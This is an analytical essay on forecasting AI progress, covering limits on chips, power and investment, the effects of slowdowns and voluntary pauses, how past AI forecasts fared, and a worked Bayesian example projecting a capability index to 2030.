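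A lab can use a model it keeps private to speed up research on the next one. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making labs report how quickly their algorithms are improving, how much of the research AI does, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ord would also have labs report how long each feedback loop takes. With those figures, outsiders could estimate r much better, and they might learn of an acceleration months before a release revealed it.

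## What happens if investment stops growing so fast?

AI's recent acceleration, including the one METR found at Anthropic, happened while labs were buying far more computing power every year. They can't keep doing that until 2036. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta raised their capital expenditure by roughly 70% a year, from about $230 billion in 2024 to a planned $650 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend more in 2034 than the $32 trillion the American economy now produces in a year, and about as much in 2036 as the whole world now produces.

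### When would each limit bind?

The leading labs' spending on computing is growing faster than the supply of chips. Anthropic's is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to its *AI scaling*. A lab can outgrow the market only by taking a larger share of it. If a lab had a tenth of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled it every year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would have all of it in under five years. Epoch AI expects the top labs' growth to depend more directly on chip production within a few years.

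AI chip production has grown so quickly partly because manufacturers could convert capacity built for other products. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how they switched from video-game chips to AI chips, which helped the world's AI computing capacity grow 1,000-fold from the start of 2022. Much of that capacity has now been converted. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four chip designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to processors.

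80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) estimates that AI already takes about half of the most advanced chipmaking capacity. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories. Those need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML's output might allow just 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by 56% a year.

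Electricity could become scarce at about the same time. 80,000 Hours expects AI chips to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold rise would bring their share to 40%. Supplying a single large site is even harder. Epoch projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Companies could spread training across several sites, and they could afford two or three times the current price of power because it is a small part of the cost of running AI, so a shortage seems more likely to delay data centres than to stop them.

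Money could run short before chips or power do. Even if each of the four big builders earned $100 billion a year, as Alphabet did in 2024, their profits wouldn't cover $650 billion of investment. Further growth increasingly depends on lenders and shareholders, whose confidence fell along with the market in autumn 2026. Epoch AI expects investors to wait to see what one round of data centres earns before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer, and Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold rise in compute adds about a year between starting a project and using it.

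It is even harder to predict when local opposition might slow investment. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A town that rejects a data centre doesn't necessarily reduce the national total, because the developer can build elsewhere. The effect would be much larger if whole states rejected data centres, or if finding a willing town added months to every project.

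None of this rules out rapid growth until 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, found no compelling reason why training compute couldn't keep growing four- to fivefold a year until then. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and five years of fourfold growth would bring the largest training run to about 5 × 10^29. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that chip supply would allow a run of about 9 × 10^29, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. Fourfold growth would pass that central estimate about five months after reaching 5 × 10^29, but fivefold growth would pass it before 2030.

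Training runs can't keep getting longer, either. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach this length around 2027.

Some past forecasts of a slowdown came too early. In 2022, CSET warned that growth in computing power would slow and that researchers would have to rely more on other approaches. AI computing capacity then rose 1,000-fold.

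### What would happen to capability?

If spending stopped growing, total computing power would still increase, because companies would add new chips to the ones they already had. Suppose sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and spending then stays level while each dollar buys 30% more every year. If companies kept their old chips running, the total would grow by 78% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third, down from 150% a year when spending was still growing.

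A complete halt in the growth of compute would be harsher. Suppose training compute, which has been growing fourfold a year, stays flat while algorithmic efficiency keeps rising sixfold. Effective compute would then grow sixfold a year instead of 24-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the new pace is this share of the old one:

ln 6 / ln 24 = 1.79 / 3.18 = 56%

In Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models, each tenfold gain adds about 9.2 ECI points. At that rate, the yearly improvement would fall from about 13 points to 7.

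That is optimistic, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and discoveries get harder. As an extreme case, suppose algorithmic efficiency depends only on the total research compute a lab has ever used. While research compute quadruples each year, the running total also quadruples, and efficiency rises sixfold. If research compute then stays level, each year adds the same amount to a growing total, so efficiency grows more slowly each year.

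| Year after compute stops growing | Growth in total research compute used | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Overall pace, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4-fold | 3.1-fold | 35% |
| Second | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 19% |
| Third | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 13% |
| Fifth | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 8% |

AI systems that do research could partly make up for slower growth in compute. Under Redwood Research's Cobb-Douglas formula, a lab whose research compute stopped quadrupling each year would need its research labour to grow an extra 3.1-fold a year to compensate. Tadepalli's estimate of a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency would let the lab run 2.5 times as many AI researchers on the same chips each year. That would provide most of the extra growth it needs, even without any improvement in the AIs' ability, but this assumes that AI can do all the research and that efficiency keeps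 rising as fast as before.

Even if AI made up for the whole loss, algorithms would only keep improving sixfold a year, so overall progress would run at 56% of its old pace. To return to the old pace without more compute, algorithms would have to improve 24-fold a year, which could happen in a software intelligence explosion.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. It assumes that research compute alone drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. In its model, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would also halve horizon growth.

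They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In that case, AI would reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

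To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Horizons rose with training compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. When they allowed for this flattening, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference. Halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

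The dates are outdated because they are based on horizons that double every seven months, and the recent doubling time is about four months. 80,000 Hours extrapolates the faster trend to month-long tasks at 80% reliability in 2028, which is earlier than Whitfill and colleagues' trend date for 50% reliability.

Their rule is still useful for estimating how much a chip shortage would slow AI progress. If compute grew 1.56-fold a year instead of fourfold, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about every year instead of every four months. Going from month-long to year-long tasks would then take 3.7 years instead of 14 months.

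### Transformative AI by 2030, or a slowdown?

80,000 Hours uses these limits to argue that AI will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. Labs need more and more chips and researchers to maintain the pace, and both will become harder to find between 2028 and 2032. If growth in both slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. Labs could avoid the slowdown only if revenue from AI could pay for continued expansion or AI took over enough of the research.

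The argument for a slowdown is convincing, but the slower pace would still be fast by older standards. The best models have been gaining about 14 ECI points a year, or 28 in two years. If the same gain took five to seven years, they would improve by four to six points a year, compared with about six for models without reasoning.

80,000 Hours also argues that AGI becomes much less likely each year once growth slows, but this is less clear. If AGI needs a certain amount of effective compute, slower growth makes it less likely to arrive in any given year. But if it needs a missing idea, such as a way for models to learn on the job, the chance of finding that idea depends on how much research people and AI are doing. A lab that stops expanding in 2030 would still be doing far more research than it is now, so the yearly chance might stay high for some time.

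80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 40% chance of transformative AI within the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. It says these estimates can easily change by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

Some forecasters think AI will take over AI research before chips run short. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article calls METR's report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data in that report, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between 2027 and, say, 2031. If AI takes over the research by 2027, limits on chip supply in 2029 would come too late to prevent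 the first acceleration, but they could still reduce how far it went.

### Do pauses store up later jumps?

Companies can also slow down by choice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

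The AI Futures Project expects the delay to slow progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, six more weeks of work would make a training run about 23% more efficient.

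Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. A waiting period causes a longer delay than a single late training run because it lengthens every round in which one model helps to build the next.

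Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The essay takes Anthropic's mention of the delay in its October share filing as a sign that the delay is real, since false statements to investors carry legal risk.

A pause can lead to a jump in AI progress when it ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, a store of unused progress. If developers agree to limit how low pretraining loss can go, they can keep discovering better methods that they aren't allowed to use in full. If they move chips away from capabilities research, they can move them back later.

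For example, suppose a lab trains no new models for a year but its algorithms improve sixfold. At 9.2 ECI points for every tenfold gain, its first model after the pause would score about seven points higher than its last one because of the better algorithms, or about 13 points higher if the lab had also quadrupled its compute. Outsiders would see a flat year followed by a jump. But the new model would be no better than if the lab had not paused, and probably slightly worse, because the lab would have had no new models to help with its research.

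Larsen and colleagues still favour slowing down. They argue that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. Governments or companies could also lift the limits gradually, or keep them. The case for a pause is weakest when developers use the time to prepare for a race and do little to make their models safer.

Rivals could use a slowdown to catch up. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that such pauses are rare because a company can lose customers, investors and researchers with each week of delay.

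Slowing down may shrink a lab's lead less than it seems. A lab that halved its training compute would lose just under three ECI points, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Chinese labs would have fewer advances to copy if American labs slowed down.

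A shortage of money would probably lead to a smaller jump in progress afterwards than a voluntary pause would. A lab that pauses can keep buying chips and use them all when it resumes, whereas a lab that runs out of money stops ordering them. If chipmakers then cancelled new factories, the industry would need years to make up the lost capacity. The later jump would be larger if investment slumped after companies had finished their data centres, because surviving labs could rent the idle chips cheaply and use them to test several years of accumulated ideas.

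## How should a forecaster use the gap?

A ten-year AI forecast combines guesses about how much computing power labs will have, what their models will be able to do, and how much people will use and pay for them. Since 2021, forecasters have published predictions with specific dates for all of these, and enough of those dates have passed to show where such predictions tend to go wrong.

### How good were earlier forecasts?

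In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts on the threats, and others were superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

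| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models produced all four results, so the four mistakes weren't independent. But the forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

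Across the 38 questions on all subjects that had come due, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. This is partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

It can be hard to know which AI trend to extend. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own predictions along with other people's. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. The faster pace continued. In August 2025 he predicted a best FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. Models reached 40% a year early, and 94% by September 2026.

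The mathematical results surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI helped prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a 60% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, even counting cases where it only gave substantial help. Todd himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

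Researchers had also been cautious about programming. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, who gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Agents have since written web browsers and compilers, which are harder.

Forecasts for a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in one survey for the end of 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were about 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they expected 88% and the best model got 81%. A small error in the estimated yearly rate of progress has little effect on a one-year forecast but a large effect on a five-year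 one.

### Do people expect AI to spread too quickly?

The record clearly shows that forecasters underestimate what AI can do, but not that they overestimate how soon people will use it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had already reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought people would be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Todd's own revenue forecast was probably too high. His median for the leading developers at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached only about $130 billion by the autumn.

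The predictions that were much too fast came mainly from prominent people talking about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks this as a miss. The number of American radiologists rose 17% between 2014 and 2023. Ford and General Motors made a similar mistake about driverless cars. A forecaster can extend the past trend in revenue, but nobody had a trend to extend for the replacement of radiologists.

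Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth are mostly untested. Most forecasters expected little effect by now, and there has been little. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey in which economists, superforecasters and the public all expected growth of no more than 4% a year, even if AI improved rapidly. Only AI industry insiders expected more. The survey's forecasts are for 2030 and beyond, so they can't be checked yet.

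### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* depicts AI automating all coding in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a good forecasting record. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* could pass for a slightly muddled history of the next four years.

The scenario's timing was not every author's median forecast. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland explains that it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

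*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. That figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, partly because seven were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

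Kokotajlo's forecast moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In the table below, an automated coder is AI so good that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, at which the lab would prefer its AI to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The April revision comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

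| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the last revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

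When a model gives a reported result less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, but so may the reported result. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up only 1.3-fold. AI's 80% share of that speedup would be a factor of 1.23, to which the model would have given a much higher probability. The simulations that survived are also unusual. In a typical one, AI had as much research taste as a median researcher by September 2026, although OpenAI's researchers complain that agents lack research taste.

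In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the revision but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks people could have made much of the revision months earlier, based on what the labs had already said.

Forecasts that keep moving in the same direction are a warning sign, and someone who expects to shorten a forecast again next year should shorten it now. A two-year review of the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* estimates that median expert forecasts for AGI moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years, though definitions varied.

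### Predictions by company leaders

Company leaders make some of the boldest predictions about AI. The table lists seven, including two from people quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

| Prediction | Made by | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk, xAI, late 2024 | Missed |
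| AI will write 90% of code by the end of 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Missed |
| AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Missed according to AI Forecast Ledger, but debatable |
| AI will solve important open problems in mathematics | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, July 2025 | Came true in 2026 |
| OpenAI will have an automated research intern by September 2026 | Altman, autumn 2025 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
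| AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Amodei, early 2025 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI | Not yet due |

Whether Altman was right about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 depends on what "joining the workforce" means. Few companies had anything like an AI employee that year, but Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September. Critics called Schmidt's prediction fantasy at the time.

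By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled 5 of its 11 predictions and counted only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. It credits that prediction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who isn't a company leader and had given it a probability of only "at least 16%". The site also picks the loudest claims, which are more likely to be wrong. Todd rates company leaders' predictions more favorably. He thinks a forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Allowing that extra time works for predictions about products and test scores, but Musk's prediction is already almost a year overdue.

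OpenAI's prediction of an automated research intern is the hardest to grade. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. Much of OpenAI's evidence measures how heavily its staff use agents. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. Heavy use suggests that researchers find the agents valuable, but it doesn't show how often an agent can finish a task that would take a person several days.

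The test would have been stronger if OpenAI had chosen a set of such tasks and a required success rate in advance, then let outsiders judge the results. It could still do this for the automated researcher it hopes to have by March 2028. If it doesn't publish a standard, outsiders may again have to rely on the company's own account of whether it succeeded.

### Who gains from overclaiming or underclaiming?

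A company raising money benefits if investors believe transformative AI is close. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* compares relying on AI chief executives' timelines to relying on tobacco executives about the safety of tobacco. The comparison is a little harsh, since AI leaders' forecasts have often been more accurate than those of independent experts. Their motive to exaggerate is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't prove the claims false.

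Labs also have reasons to say too little. A lab that reveals how it sped up its research helps its rivals, and one that reports dangerous abilities may invite regulation. If a lab's safety policy requires expensive precautions once progress reaches a certain rate, its managers have a reason to estimate that progress is just below that rate.

Independent forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a slowdown, and short timelines make the case for one more urgent. METR needs companies' cooperation to study their models, and Mother Jones reports that some critics therefore doubt it can act as a check on Anthropic. A commentator who has spent years predicting a crash would be embarrassed to admit that AI works.

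Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. OpenAI disclosed that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This disclosure is more persuasive than the company's announcement of an intern, because OpenAI had little to gain from publishing the disclosure.

### Forecasting each part separately

A forecaster should write down separate predictions for inputs such as chips and spending, for capability, for use and for revenue, then check whether they are consistent. Each prediction needs its own evidence. Benchmarks are useful evidence of capability but can badly overstate performance on real tasks, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

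Deriving one of these predictions from another can give absurd results. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If that rule held and the best models kept gaining 14 points a year, Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion would grow about 5,400-fold in four years, to more than three times what the world now produces in a year. The update rejects that extrapolation and assumes slower revenue growth.

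Capability forecasts should depend explicitly on compute. A forecast such as "The best model will score 225 in 2030" relies on an unstated assumption about chip supply, so if it turns out to be wrong, the forecaster can't tell whether the mistake was about AI or about chip production. It is better to make one forecast for continued rapid growth in compute and another for a slowdown, and to estimate separately how likely each is.

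Conditional forecasts can also show which evidence would settle a disagreement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports how likely eight experts and ten superforecasters thought it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups then estimated the chance again, supposing that AI had beaten people at open-ended, month-long research projects. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, so such a result would remove most of their disagreement. They would have learned little from AI beating people at day-long tasks, because many already expected it.

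Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, AI had done significantly worse at conditional questions. A forecaster might therefore ask AI how much Amazon will spend next year, but should be warier of its answer about what models could do if Amazon spent half as much.

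The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* finds inflated valuations alongside real breakthroughs, so a forecaster should let share prices change a capability forecast only by changing the estimate of available compute.

### A worked example: the ECI in 2030

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the best public ECI score in December 2030. The trend was at about 169 in early December 2026. The forecaster considers three average rates of progress over the next four years:

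- a slowdown to 7 points a year, about what the earlier calculation gave for flat training compute
- a steady trend of 14 points a year, as since September 2024
- a break to 28 points a year, double the recent pace, whether through faster growth or a large jump

The forecaster also thinks there is an even chance that compute will keep growing about as fast as now until 2030.

| Scenario | Score in December 2030 | Chance if compute keeps growing fast | Chance if compute growth slows sharply | Overall chance |
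|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 197 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Steady trend | 225 | 55% | 35% | 45% |
| Break | 281 | 35% | 25% | 30% |

These probabilities are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. The steady trend gets the most weight because the index has followed it for two years and simple extrapolation has been hard to beat. The break gets 30% because of METR's findings at Anthropic, and better software or a new method could cause it without many more chips. As a rough check, *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts gave slow progress by 2030 a 28% chance on average, and rapid progress 23%. However, its scenarios are different, and one reader disputes how it reports the answers.

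The average of the three scores, weighted by probability, is 235:

0.25 × 197 + 0.45 × 225 + 0.30 × 281 ≈ 235

That average is a poor single guess because it falls between two scenarios. To get a range, the forecaster also has to allow for uncertainty within each scenario. If the yearly rates have standard deviations of 2 points for the slowdown and the steady trend, and 6 points for the break, the combined forecast has a median of 226 and an 80% range of 195 to 291. The score has about an 11% chance of being within five points of 235, compared with 21% for 225.

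The range is wide because the scenarios are very different. Over four years, the slowdown would add 28 points, the steady trend 56 and the break 112. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored about 40 points more than GPT-4. Epoch AI would need much harder benchmarks to measure a 112-point gain.

A fall in AI share prices should change this forecast only slightly. If it led the forecaster to lower the chance of continued fast growth in compute from 50% to 40%, the probability of the slowdown would rise from 25% to 28%, while the probability of the steady trend would fall to 43% and that of the break to 29%.

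### Changing the weights

New evidence about capability can move the weights much further. Bayes' rule multiplies each scenario's old probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that scenario is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

new probability = old probability × chance of the evidence in that scenario / overall chance of the evidence

Suppose the forecaster decides in advance to check whether the best public score reaches 190 by December 2027. The steady trend would put it at 183. The forecaster gives a score of at least 190 a 5% chance in the slowdown, 10% on the steady trend and 60% in the break. The last figure isn't higher because a break might not start until 2028 or later. The overall chance of reaching 190 is:

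0.25 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 23.75%

| Scenario | Before | If a model reaches 190 | If none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 25% | 5% | 31% |
| Steady trend | 45% | 19% | 53% |
| Break | 30% | 76% | 16% |
| Average forecast for 2030 | 235 | 266 | 225 |

Reaching 190 would more than double the probability of a break, while falling short would roughly halve it. Choosing the test and its probabilities beforehand stops the forecaster from explaining away an unwelcome result. The update depends heavily on the 10% chance of reaching 190 under the steady trend. If that figure were 30%, because scores often run a few points ahead of their trend, reaching 190 would raise the probability of a break only to 55%.

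A forecaster using this method can easily count the same evidence twice. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting an automated coder gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. By November, METR had reported results that the model all three fed into had not predicted. Several of the methods in the November revision also rely on information from Anthropic, including its staff's estimates of their own productivity and its index of how much research Claude does. If one of Anthropic's models reached 190 and METR then reported that the company's scores were rising unusually fast, the forecaster should not multiply by both as if they were independent.
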